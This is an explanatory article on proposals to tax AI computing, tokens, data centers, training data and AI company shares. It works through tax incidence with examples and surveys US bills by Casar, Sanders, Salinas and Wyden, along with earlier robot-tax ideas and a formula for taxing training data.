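# Taxing AI computing, training data and AI use

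## What an AI tax is and what it is meant to do

An AI tax is a tax specifically on artificial intelligence, whether on the chips and electricity that run it, the data it uses, the text it produces, or the companies that sell it. AI companies are also subject to ordinary taxes on profits, property and sales, and some economists would rather fix those than add new ones. Most AI taxes are still proposals, but Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data center electricity, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University (Faivre and Cen, 2026).

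The range of possible taxes is wide. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorts them by who would pay. Ten fall on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers who automate. The last five are general reforms, such as a value-added tax or a wealth tax, which many of their supporters would want even if AI did not exist. (An "alignment tax", a phrase from AI safety research for the cost of making a model safe, is not a tax.)

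### The path of one request

Suppose a paralegal pastes a ten-page contract into a law firm's research application and asks for a summary. The company that makes the application probably has no AI model of its own, so it sends the contract to a model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer's software splits the text into tokens, which are pieces often shorter than a word. Ten pages come to roughly 7,000 tokens, and the model writes a summary of perhaps 500 more. The developer bills the application company for both, usually at a price per million tokens.

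Running a finished model for a user in this way is called inference. Engineers measure the arithmetic involved in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOP per token for each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore does about 200 billion FLOP per token, and about 1.5 quadrillion for the contract and its summary. Specialised chips do this arithmetic. "Compute" means their processing power, whether measured in FLOP, hours of chip time or chips bought. The developer may own its chips or rent them from a cloud provider, which keeps them in a data center. The building uses electricity to run the chips and often water to cool them.

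A tax on tokens sold would not cover the compute that the developer used earlier to train the model. Training means adjusting the model's parameters until it predicts its training data well, and it takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of data. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, as Faivre and Cen note. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on that much data would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the same model would later use to process 45 trillion tokens for its users.

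Each transaction in the AI supply chain leaves a bill, a meter reading or a customs record, and a government could base a tax on any of these.

| Link in the chain | What a government could tax | Who would owe the tax | What the tax reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips bought or imported | Importer or data center operator | Training and inference |
| Data center | Electricity, water, property | Data center operator | Training and inference, often with other computing |
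| Cloud provider | Chip-hours, FLOP or the rental bill | Customer renting the chips | Training and inference on rented chips |
| Model developer, before release | Training FLOP or training data | Developer | Training |
| Model developer, after release | Tokens, or a share of the token bill | Application company or other buyer | Inference |
| Application | Subscription price | Law firm, as user | Inference |
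| Workplace | Jobs that AI replaces | Law firm, as employer | Automation, whatever technology does it |

A tax on profits could apply to any company in the chain. The industry doesn't divide neatly into separate stages, though. Google designs chips, runs data centers, trains models and sells applications, so no outside customer rents the compute for much of its AI work. Faivre and Cen warn that other large firms might build their own data centers if legislators taxed only purchased compute. Legislators could close that gap by taxing a company's internal use as well, but internal use has no sale price, so the tax would have to be a fixed sum per unit of compute. It is also unclear who counts as a developer. Almost every company that builds on someone else's model adjusts it with some further training, and a tax on all training would push those companies toward using models without adjusting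 them.

### The tax terms, in one small market

Suppose the application company buys 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million, for $1,000 in total. The *tax base* is the quantity or value the government taxes, which here could be either the 100 million tokens or the $1,000. A *per-unit* rate is a fixed sum for each unit, so a rate of $1 per million tokens would raise $100. An *ad valorem* rate is a percentage of the price, so a rate of 10 percent would also raise $100. If the price falls to $5 per million and the company buys the same number of tokens, the per-unit tax still raises $100, but the ad valorem tax raises only $50.

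Tax law also separates the taxpayer, who owes the money, from the remitter, who sends it to the government. A shop remits the sales tax that its customers owe, and a model developer could do the same for its buyers. Neither role determines the tax's *incidence*, meaning who ends up poorer because of it. Suppose the $1 tax raises the buyer's price from $10 to $10.60 per million tokens, including the tax. The developer keeps $9.60 after tax, so the buyer bears 60 cents of each dollar of tax and the developer bears 40 cents.

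The split depends on how easily the buyer can buy less and the seller can sell less. Economists measure this by *elasticity*, the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by one percent. If the 6 percent price rise leads the company to cut its purchases from 100 million tokens to 91 million, a 9 percent drop, the elasticity of demand is −1.5. A buyer who could hardly cut back would bear more of the tax.

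The government now collects $91, but buyers and sellers no longer trade 9 million tokens that they would have traded without the tax. The value of those lost trades is the *deadweight loss*. The gap between what the buyer would have paid and what the seller needed ranges from almost zero to $1 per million tokens, so the loss is about half of 9 × $1, or $4.50. If the tax doubles, and supply and demand are straight lines, the loss quadruples to $18, because the largest gap and the number of lost trades both double.

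So far, the tax does only harm, apart from raising revenue. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that this calculation changes when an activity imposes costs on outsiders, which economists now call externalities. Suppose every million tokens adds $1 to the electricity bills of households near the data center. A *Pigouvian tax* equals the harm that one more unit does to others, so here it is $1 per million tokens. The lost trades still cost $4.50, but the households avoid $9 of harm, so society gains $4.50 overall. If the true harm is 20 cents per million tokens, the same $1 tax spares the households only $1.80, and society loses $2.70. Nobody has a good per-unit estimate for most of the harms that people attribute to AI, and Faivre and Cen concede that even the cost of electricity and water use varies from place to place.

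*Earmarking* means reserving revenue by law for a stated purpose. A legislature could set aside $30 of the $91 for repairs to the local grid and put the other $61 into the general budget. US fuel taxes, for example, go into a fund for highways. Without an earmark, the government would not have to spend any of the $91 on the households whose bills went up.

### Three aims and the bases they call for

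Some supporters of an AI tax want it to slow AI down. To do that, it must fall on something the taxpayer can reduce, as closely tied as possible to the feared harm. If the fear is that a model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control, the harm may be irreversible once the model exists, which favors taxing the computing used to train it. If the fear is that companies will replace workers too quickly, the harm grows with use, which favors taxing tokens or AI services.

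Both have weaknesses as ways to slow AI. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a Tax Policy Center commentary, Gordon and Patel observe that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient, and that a token tax falls on productive and wasteful uses alike. Faivre and Cen worry that developers would restructure to stay below any threshold based on training compute or model size. To address the risks of very large models, they suggest taxing excess profits instead, which would collect money from the biggest developers but not discourage any particular training run.

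Another aim is to pay for reducing AI's risks and costs, including through public oversight. The sums for oversight are small so far. Faivre and Cen report that for fiscal year 2026, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A narrow charge on the activities that create the need for supervision, such as the largest training runs or high-risk uses, could cover that. The rate would have to match the regulator's budget, not an estimate of harm. Fees on tobacco companies already help pay for the US government's tobacco regulation.

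Repairing the local effects of data centers costs more, and electricity seems a suitable base for a tax to fund it. A tax per kilowatt-hour rewards companies for using less power, while a tax on reserved capacity rewards them for steady, predictable demand. The capacity tax may help neighbours more, because utilities build for the demand they expect and can sometimes pass the cost of unused capacity on to households.

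The third aim, replacing or redistributing revenue as income shifts from labor to capital, involves far larger sums. Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026) attributes about three quarters of US federal tax revenue to labor. Payroll taxes bring in roughly 36 percent of the total, and individual income tax brings in 49 percent, most of it from wages and retirement income. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes to raise $404 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The payroll figure is more than 30,000 times the $55 million for AI research at the standards institute. A tax meant to replace even part of this revenue needs a broad base that grows with AI's gains, such as profits, capital income or consumer spending. Korinek and Lockwood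 favor taxing AI services sold to final consumers over taxing compute.

Other supporters of redistribution would start with the existing tax code. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, compare a business that buys a $500,000 machine with one that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years. The first can deduct the whole cost from its taxable income in the year of purchase, while the second has to spread the deduction over the decade. They also describe a more radical option, a tax that AI companies would pay in their own shares, which would give the public part ownership of the companies.

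Some people doubt that AI will cause a shortfall in tax revenue. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from a think tank that opposes the tax, puts labor's share of US income at about 57 percent and calculates that it would have to drop by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. Over the past 73 years it has declined by about 0.1 percent a year. This is a fair reply to the claim that automation has already depleted tax revenue, but it is weaker as a forecast, because AI may break with the trend and revenue can fall short of what displaced workers need without actually falling. Gordon and Patel cite a more direct test, a model by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner. In every scenario they ran, AI reduced projected federal debt, by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP over three decades, because growth brought in more tax, even though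 much of the new income was capital income, which the government taxes lightly. The reduction was largest when workers lost jobs and the gains went to those with the highest incomes.

The aims also conflict. According to Gordon and Patel, a tax that sharply reduces AI use destroys its own base, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. In the invented market, the $1 tax raised $91 when it cut purchases by 9 percent, but it would have raised only $10 if it had cut them by 90 percent. The conflict is mildest when the aim is to fund oversight, because a regulator costs little, so a tax could slow AI considerably and still pay for one.

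### From robots to tokens

Legislators were discussing the idea well before chatbots. Social Europe's *Taxing The Robots?* (2017) recounts that in May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, suggested in a draft report that companies might have to disclose how much robotics and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could tax that contribution. By January 2017 the legal affairs committee had gone further. A recital in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) proposed examining a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using one, to support and retrain people who lost their jobs. Parliament rejected the proposal on 16 February, which pleased the robotics industry, Insurance Journal (2017) reported. The resolution Parliament adopted that day, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), omits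 the recital.

That same week, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave the robot tax its best-known defence in an interview with the news site Quartz. He argued that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so a robot that takes over the work should be taxed at a similar level. Gates wanted to use the money for retraining and to slow the adoption of automation "somewhat" (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). He feared that public anger might lead to bans on parts of the technology, and thought a tax would be better. By September, Jane Kim, a San Francisco supervisor who had read the interview, was consulting technology leaders and labor groups about a local robot tax (Fortune, 2017).

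Gates's tax was based on the wages a company would have paid if it had not automated, which can be hard to determine. Wamhoff and colleagues show that the lost wages are easy to identify when a call center replaces its staff with chatbots, but hard to identify when a law firm simply hires fewer junior lawyers. A new company that never employed anyone has no lost payroll to tax. Taxes on compute and tokens avoid this problem because somebody already counts both, but they aren't tied to displaced workers, so a token that helps a nurse is taxed the same as one that replaces a clerk. ITIF traces the compute tax back to Gates, and the two taxes do share a motive, but they have different bases. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, doubts that tokens are easier to define, and told Bloomberg Government that it is as hard to say what one token is as what one robot is.

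In mid-May 2026, Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress. By late June, proposals ranged from token taxes to an excise on data center energy, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Gates commented again in August, this time on how best to tax AI, according to MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026). By the start of September, there was a bill for an excise tax on tokens. In *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes the tax as a way to pay for work in construction, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment.

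## Proposals to tax computing, tokens and data centers

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggested a "token tax" fourteen months before Representative Greg Casar introduced his token tax bill in August 2026. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. As part of the response, he suggested that each time someone uses a model and the company makes money, perhaps 3 percent of that revenue would go to the government, which would redistribute it "in some way". He admitted that this was not in his economic interest.

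Amodei's "token tax" is a charge on revenue, so collecting it would not require counting tokens. Axios said it could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as fast as he expects. At a rate of 3 percent, raising $1 trillion would require about $33 trillion in sales, which is more than the entire US economy produced in 2025.

Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of universal basic income, argues in *Tax the Bots* that governments generally tax what they want less of, so the US should stop taxing labor and start taxing AI. He cites Amodei's 3 percent rate and would use the money for a basic income, among other things. But at that rate, replacing the $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes alone would require $60 trillion of AI revenue.

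Anthropic has been more guarded than its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) includes taxes on compute and tokens among nine groups of policy ideas, and concludes that these taxes "deserve serious study" even though they would cut the company's revenue. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) sorts policies by how high unemployment rises: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, or beyond any historical peak. Levies on AI use appear only at the highest level, alongside higher capital gains taxes and broad consumption taxes, and Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate any of them. In an essay the same month, Amodei wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a basic income, Fortune (2026) reported.

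### Percentage taxes and flat taxes on tokens

In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes adding a surcharge of, for example, 10 percent to token charges before mass unemployment occurs. The leading AI companies would collect it from their customers, and he says DuckDuckGo would be willing to pay. The money would go into a fund outside the general budget, which Congress could draw on only to support displaced workers. Weinberg would leave the details of that support for later, because nobody knows yet who will lose work or when.

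He picked 10 percent because it roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes. But if a company replaces a clerk earning $50,000 a year with $2,000 worth of tokens, it stops paying about $5,000 in payroll taxes and starts paying $200 in token tax. The surcharge removes only a little of the tax advantage of automating, and it removes less as AI gets cheaper.

Bill Gates's proposal of August 2026 has the same purpose. OnLabor reports that he and executives at the investment firm Bridgewater want a consumption tax on AI tokens and robots, so that the tax system stops rewarding employers for replacing people. They object in part that companies can deduct spending on machines. Companies can deduct wages too, so the difference is in payroll tax and how quickly a company may take the deduction.

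The investor Mark Cuban has proposed that commercial AI providers pay a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. To avoid holding back innovation, he would exempt open-source models, which anyone can download, and models that people run on their own devices.

Two candidates for statewide office also proposed token taxes. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who ran for the US Senate in 2026, called for one on commercial uses of AI to fund apprenticeships, according to Roll Call. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed a tax of a fraction of a cent, Bloomberg Government reported. The effect of such a rate depends on the unit taxed. A tenth of a cent per thousand tokens comes to $1 per million tokens, but a tenth of a cent per token comes to $1,000 per million, which would end most commercial use of AI.

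This comparison of the rates uses two prices for a million tokens, 25 cents on a cheap model and $10 on a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Both are round figures within the range developers charge.

| Tax on one million tokens | Cheap model, $0.25 before tax | Frontier model, $10 before tax |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents per million (Cuban's upper limit) | $0.50, or 200% of the price | $0.50, or 5% of the price |
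| 3% of the price (Amodei) | $0.0075 | $0.30 |
| 10% of the price (Weinberg) | $0.025 | $1.00 |
| A tenth of a cent per token | $1,000, or 400,000% of the price | $1,000, or 10,000% of the price |

Cuban's tax could triple the price of the cheap model while adding only 5% to the price of the frontier model. That would nudge buyers toward expensive models, which usually need more computing per token and worry safety advocates most. His exemption for open-source models would reduce this effect, because many cheap models are open. But it would also make the tax easy to avoid, since a company could replace its whole support staff with an open model and owe nothing.

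Summarizing the paralegal's contract in the earlier example would use about 7,500 tokens, including the summary, and cost 7.5 cents with the frontier model. Cuban's tax would add at most 0.4 cents, Amodei's 0.2 cents and Weinberg's 0.75 cents. No law firm would go back to having a person summarize contracts because of that. At these rates the taxes would raise money, but slowing automation would take a much higher one.

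Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii also planned a tax on AI companies' revenue. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) quotes his office describing it as a "progressive non-deductible excise tax". Progressive means that the rate rises with the amount taxed, and non-deductible means that a company can't subtract the tax from its profits when calculating its corporate income tax. If a 3 percent tax were deductible, it would cost a profitable company only about 2.4 percent after the 21 percent corporate tax. The draft also provides federal support for state and local governments that hire people who have lost their jobs.

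### Casar's bill and its unemployment trigger

Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, changed his plan significantly between May and August. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) wanted to measure both tokens and the computing power used to train and run models, because he feared that companies would game the token count. Developers decide what a token is, so a company could bill in larger units and report fewer of them while processing the same amount of text. The computing used to process that text would stay the same, so measuring it would help check the token count.

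The bill Casar introduced on August 6, H.R. 10044, replaces computing power with revenue as the check. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, he gave the same reason as before for having a second measure. Revenue is easier to verify because companies already keep accounts of it. But computing power was the only measure that clearly covered training, so the bill does less than the op-ed's proposal to tax a company while it is still building a model.

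The mechanics are in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a website that tracks federal bills. The tax applies to certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that others can build on. Each year a company would work out two amounts and pay the larger:

- 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens it processed
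- 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies

A developer pays the amount based on tokens when its tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue. For example, a developer that earns $1 billion from AI services and processes tokens worth $1.2 billion would owe $24 million under the token calculation and $30 million under the revenue calculation, so it would pay $30 million. If it also ran a free chatbot that brought the total value of its tokens to $2 billion, the token calculation would give $40 million, and it would pay that instead.

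It is less certain whether free use would be taxed. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) describes the tax base as the value of the tokens companies *sell*, while PRIA's summary refers to tokens *processed*. A tax on processed tokens would cover free chatbots and a developer's own internal use, but someone would have to assign a market value to tokens that nobody bought. Tax authorities have argued with companies for decades over a similar problem, how to value sales between branches of the same multinational.

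The 2 and 3 percent rates apply while U-4, a version of the unemployment rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is at or below 5.0 percent. When U-4 goes above 5.0 percent, both rates rise by formula. U-4 counts people who are looking for work and those who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. Casar's model is the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes telephone service for poorer households and adjusts its fee on phone companies every quarter to raise the money it needs.

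The trigger responds to unemployment from any cause. An ordinary recession or a banking crisis would raise the tax on AI even if AI had nothing to do with it, and just when companies were least able to pay. The trigger could also miss harm to people who keep their jobs, because, as Anthropic's framework points out, their pay and security may get worse while the unemployment rate barely moves. Casar's bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study AI's effects on pay, hours and temporary work, but the findings wouldn't change the tax rate. Schatz also planned a trigger, but his would start a government response, rather than change a tax rate, if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters in a row.

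For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the company that deploys the model would owe the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. This rule avoids taxing developers that give their models away and closes much of the gap in Cuban's plan. But it has the same problem as the robot tax, which is identifying lost jobs. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt, and the Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

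All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, inspired by the New Deal's Works Progress Administration. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, housing, infrastructure and local news. The jobs would have to be full-time, at least 30 hours a week, with health insurance comparable to federal employees' and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could go to training. Casar has compared offering only retraining during mass unemployment to giving swimming lessons on the Titanic. He also calls a universal basic income "dystopic" and prefers the jobs program to it.

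Economists commonly object that taxing something businesses use does more damage than taxing profits. Casar replies that corporate profits may have little to do with AI, and that employers could lay people off long before AI companies make a profit. The second point has some force because, according to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on revenue would collect money from them now, but it would also add to their losses.

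Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that it is a safe bet because the tax will raise little unless AI replaces millions of jobs, in which case the country will need the money. That is right only if AI sales and layoffs rise and fall together. AI companies could sell a great deal to employers who keep their staff, and the tax would then raise plenty at its starting rates for a jobs program that fewer people needed.

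The House sent the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) to its Education and Workforce Committee and its Ways and Means Committee. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs were the original cosponsors, and Ro Khanna joined two weeks later. The bill has had no floor vote.

### Taxes on data centers

Other legislators prefer to tax data center buildings and electricity. In a May 2026 op-ed for Time, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposed an excise tax on data center energy, together with a wealth tax and changes to the corporate minimum tax. The AI Daily Brief noted that she was also open to "bigger and bolder proposals". According to Common Dreams, she hopes to overhaul the tax code and use the revenue to pay for free education and apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and stronger unemployment insurance. An electricity tax could cover only a small part of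 these large, permanent commitments.

A similar bill from Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon, the Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (H.R. 10102), would charge data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year and suggests spending it on public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup and infrastructure, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Raising that much would require taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which matches a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate of what US data centers used in 2023. They use more now, so the tax would probably raise more than she projects.

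A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would noticeably raise an industrial electricity bill but add little to the cost of AI. A high-end AI chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the tax would be about 1.4 cents an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, that adds 0.7 percent. The tax would also apply to every other large data center, including those that store photos or process payrolls.

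Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, began with the tax breaks that data centers already get. An August 6 white paper by his committee staff proposes ending three of them. The most important is 100 percent bonus depreciation, which lets companies write off equipment immediately. The others are Opportunity Zone incentives for investing in poorer areas and the favorable treatment of real estate investment trusts. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had introduced a bill in July, S. 5054, to end the depreciation break.

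Losing bonus depreciation delays a deduction without canceling it. Suppose a profitable operator buys $1 billion of chips. Under current law, it saves $210 million in corporate tax at once. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $42 million a year, and those savings would be worth about $191 million today at 5 percent interest. The change would cost the operator around $19 million, or 2 percent of the chips' price.

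Wyden's draft adds an excise tax on the gross receipts of companies that operate US data centers. The draft sets no rate. Wyden asked for comments by the end of August, especially on how to spend the money, and his priority is helping people who lose their jobs to AI. Like a tax on purchased compute, a tax on receipts could miss computing that companies use internally. Meta, for example, uses most of its computing itself and has no rental income from it.

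Leddy reports that Andrew Lautz, Richard DiSalvo and Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation want the tax code to treat all business investment alike, and that they warn the Warner and Wyden plans could push data centers abroad because neither applies to investment outside the US. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute has the same worry about blocking data centers, but he agrees with the Democratic committee staff that the first step is to end their subsidies, since he expects companies to build them anyway. He and the staff disagree about whether to then tax data centers more than other businesses.

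Ramzanali's catalogue of 34 ways to tax AI also includes ending federal tax preferences. According to the catalogue, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. It marks whether local, state or federal policymakers have proposed or enacted each option, or could. Electricity taxes on data centers have advanced furthest, and Virginia's is already law. Ramzanali doesn't recommend one approach in the catalogue, though he publicly supported Casar's jobs plan. Patel and Mathur (2026) published a shorter catalogue, *Taxing artificial intelligence*, at Brookings the same month.

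Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants large AI companies to pay into an AI Horizon Fund, which would support worker training and the infrastructure that AI needs. His proposal does not settle what to tax, and the fund could draw on any of the taxes above.

### Sanders's tax in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed that the government take part ownership of AI companies instead of taxing what they sell. On June 1, 2026, he described his plan as a "one-time, 50-percent tax" on the stock of the largest AI companies, Thomson Reuters reported. He introduced it as S. 4825 on June 18, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee that day, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986* (2026).

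The idea of taxing AI companies in shares comes from law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who set out a plan for generative AI companies in their paper "Sharing the Algorithm" and discuss it in Tax Notes Talk's *Taxing Generative AI*. Sanders argues that AI gets its value from books, songs, code and conversations that the public created, so the public should own part of the result.

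Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, without paying any cash. The existing owners would keep their shares, but those would now amount to half the company. If the company underpaid, the government's stake would rise to 60 percent, so the company would have to issue 150 million shares instead.

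The tax isn't quite one-time, because the Treasury must also get half of any shares the company issues later. If the company sells 10 million new shares to investors, it has to give the government another 10 million for free. The same applies to shares that employees receive as pay. The requirement would be a serious burden for developers that still lose money and depend on investors.

A company is covered if its gross receipts from AI businesses exceed $200 million a year. Osmonbekov describes the targets as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the definitions also include AI data centers, the chips and networking equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. (The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 9 × 10²⁴, would fall just below this threshold.) Nvidia and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft would all seem to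 qualify. Companies with other lines of business, such as supermarkets or search engines, would have 90 days to separate them from AI, so that the government would own half of only the AI business. It is hard to see how Google could do this, because almost all of its products use AI.

A fund would hold the shares permanently and could pay out 5 percent of its average value each year, less costs, for direct payments to Americans and for services such as health care and housing. Sanders expects the payments to be about $1,000 per person at first, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Paying that to some 340 million people would take $340 billion a year, which would require a fund of $6.8 trillion. The covered companies would then need a combined value of about $13.6 trillion, and the chipmakers and cloud businesses would have to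 account for much of it.

Sanders expects the cash to come from dividends, since the fund would not sell its shares, but it is unclear whether dividends would be large enough. Loss-making AI developers have no profits to distribute, and few fast-growing technology companies pay out close to 5 percent of their value. The government, with half the votes, could press for bigger dividends, but that would leave the companies less to spend on chips and research.

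Those votes may matter as much as the money. A seven-member commission would cast them and choose as many directors as its stake allowed. The directors could put worker welfare, public safety and the environment ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties to other shareholders. This plan would give the government a large say in how a company trains or releases a model, whereas a token tax gives it none. The plan would also tie the public's annual payment to the value of AI companies, which might make voters less willing to see those companies slow down.

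A tax paid in shares also reaches wealth that the income tax misses. ITEP, the institute where Wamhoff and colleagues work, points out that when an AI company's stock rises, its owners owe nothing until they sell. Sanders would tax the rise in value without waiting for a sale or a profit. Osmonbekov reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake, though that falls short of accepting 50 percent.

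### Outside the United States

Most rich countries already tax consumer spending on AI, because all 38 OECD members except the US have a value-added tax (VAT). A person in France who subscribes to a chatbot pays 20 percent VAT, as on most other services. Businesses can usually reclaim the VAT on what they buy, so it doesn't discourage a French company from replacing workers with AI, whereas an American-style token tax would.

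Concern about lost revenue extends beyond the United States. A Windfall Trust report cited by Bloomberg Government found that, in the worst case, displacement of workers could cut tax revenue in developed countries by 15 percent. In 2024, however, International Monetary Fund staff advised governments against special taxes on AI, because such taxes would hold back productivity and be hard to administer.

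In a proposal for the Centre for British Progress, Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy call for a British "AI Bond" that would invest in the chips, data centers and companies behind AI and spread the returns across the country. Like Sanders's plan, it aims for public ownership of part of the industry, but Britain would acquire its stake by investing, while Sanders would tax companies to get one.

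### Getting a tax through Congress

In the US Senate, a tax has a procedural advantage over a regulation. Opponents can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Budget reconciliation is the main way around this. Both houses first adopt a budget resolution that tells committees to change revenue or spending by certain amounts. The bill that follows gets at most 20 hours of debate in the Senate and can pass by a simple majority. But the Byrd rule limits what it can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't affect the budget, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose, and supporters need 60 votes to keep it.

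An excise tax on tokens or electricity changes revenue directly, so it should qualify for reconciliation. A law requiring developers to test their models, or to get a license before training one, probably would not. In 2025, Republicans tried to use reconciliation to stop states from regulating AI. Because of this limit, they had to recast the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, and the Senate then removed it 99 to 1.

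Reconciliation would not protect every provision in the current proposals. Casar's tax would probably survive, but senators could challenge the pay and leave standards for the jobs it funds. They could also challenge Sanders's 90-day deadline for breaking up companies, which looks like regulation. A compute tax high enough to stop all large training runs would also be vulnerable, because it would raise almost nothing and opponents could argue that this revenue was incidental.

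Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale (2026) reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. They will write the budget resolution and run the tax committees, and Wyden is in line to chair the Finance Committee. The pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Casar, Sanders, Salinas and Warner will have to reintroduce theirs.

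The bigger obstacle is now President Trump, who can veto a reconciliation bill like any other. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Republicans disagree about taxing AI. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Roll Call that a tax would slow AI down and send it elsewhere, and that he would rather have decisions about it made in America than in China. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the push to tax AI companies "not bad". Democrats can pass an AI tax without either senator's vote, but to override a veto they would need dozens more Republicans to support it.

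## Proposals to tax training data

Training data is the text, code, images and recordings that a model learns from. Some people want to charge AI companies for using it, in order to slow the development of the most general models, which need enormous amounts of data. Others want the companies to pay the writers, artists and internet users who produced it. These aims lead to very different designs. To slow AI, a charge has to make large training runs much more expensive, but it doesn't matter who gets the money. A charge meant to pay creators has to reach the right people, and it works best if AI companies keep growing, because their sales provide the money.

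### A formula for slowing general models

At a 2023 hackathon on AI governance, two participants drafted a data tax to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. They decided against a flat charge per gigabyte. Someone who counts the most common English words on the entire internet processes a huge amount of data without creating any danger, and genomics and medical imaging also use very large files. Large language models combine a lot of data with a lot of parameters, so the draft multiplies the two:

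Tax = max(r × P × D₂ − A, 0) − max(r × P × D₁ − A, 0)

P is the number of parameters. D₁ is the amount of data, in bytes, that the model had learned from before this round of training, and D₂ is the total afterwards. The rate, r, is in dollars per byte per parameter, and would be lower for images than for text because image files are larger. A is an exemption for small projects. For a model trained from scratch, D₁ is zero and the second half of the formula disappears.

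The subtraction prevents a developer from lowering its tax by training a model in stages. If it trains a model on 30 terabytes (30 trillion bytes) and later on another 30, it pays tax on the first 30 and then only on the added data, so the total is the same as if it had trained on all 60 at once.

To find a rate, the draft sets the exemption to zero and aims for a tax of $1 billion on GPT-3, the model family behind the original ChatGPT. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and an assumed 45 terabytes of training text, so the rate r is about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars. The tax on a skin cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would be 73 cents, even at the rate for text. A frontier model might have a trillion parameters and be trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. Its tax would be 10¹² × 6 × 10¹³ × 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶, or $7.6 billion.

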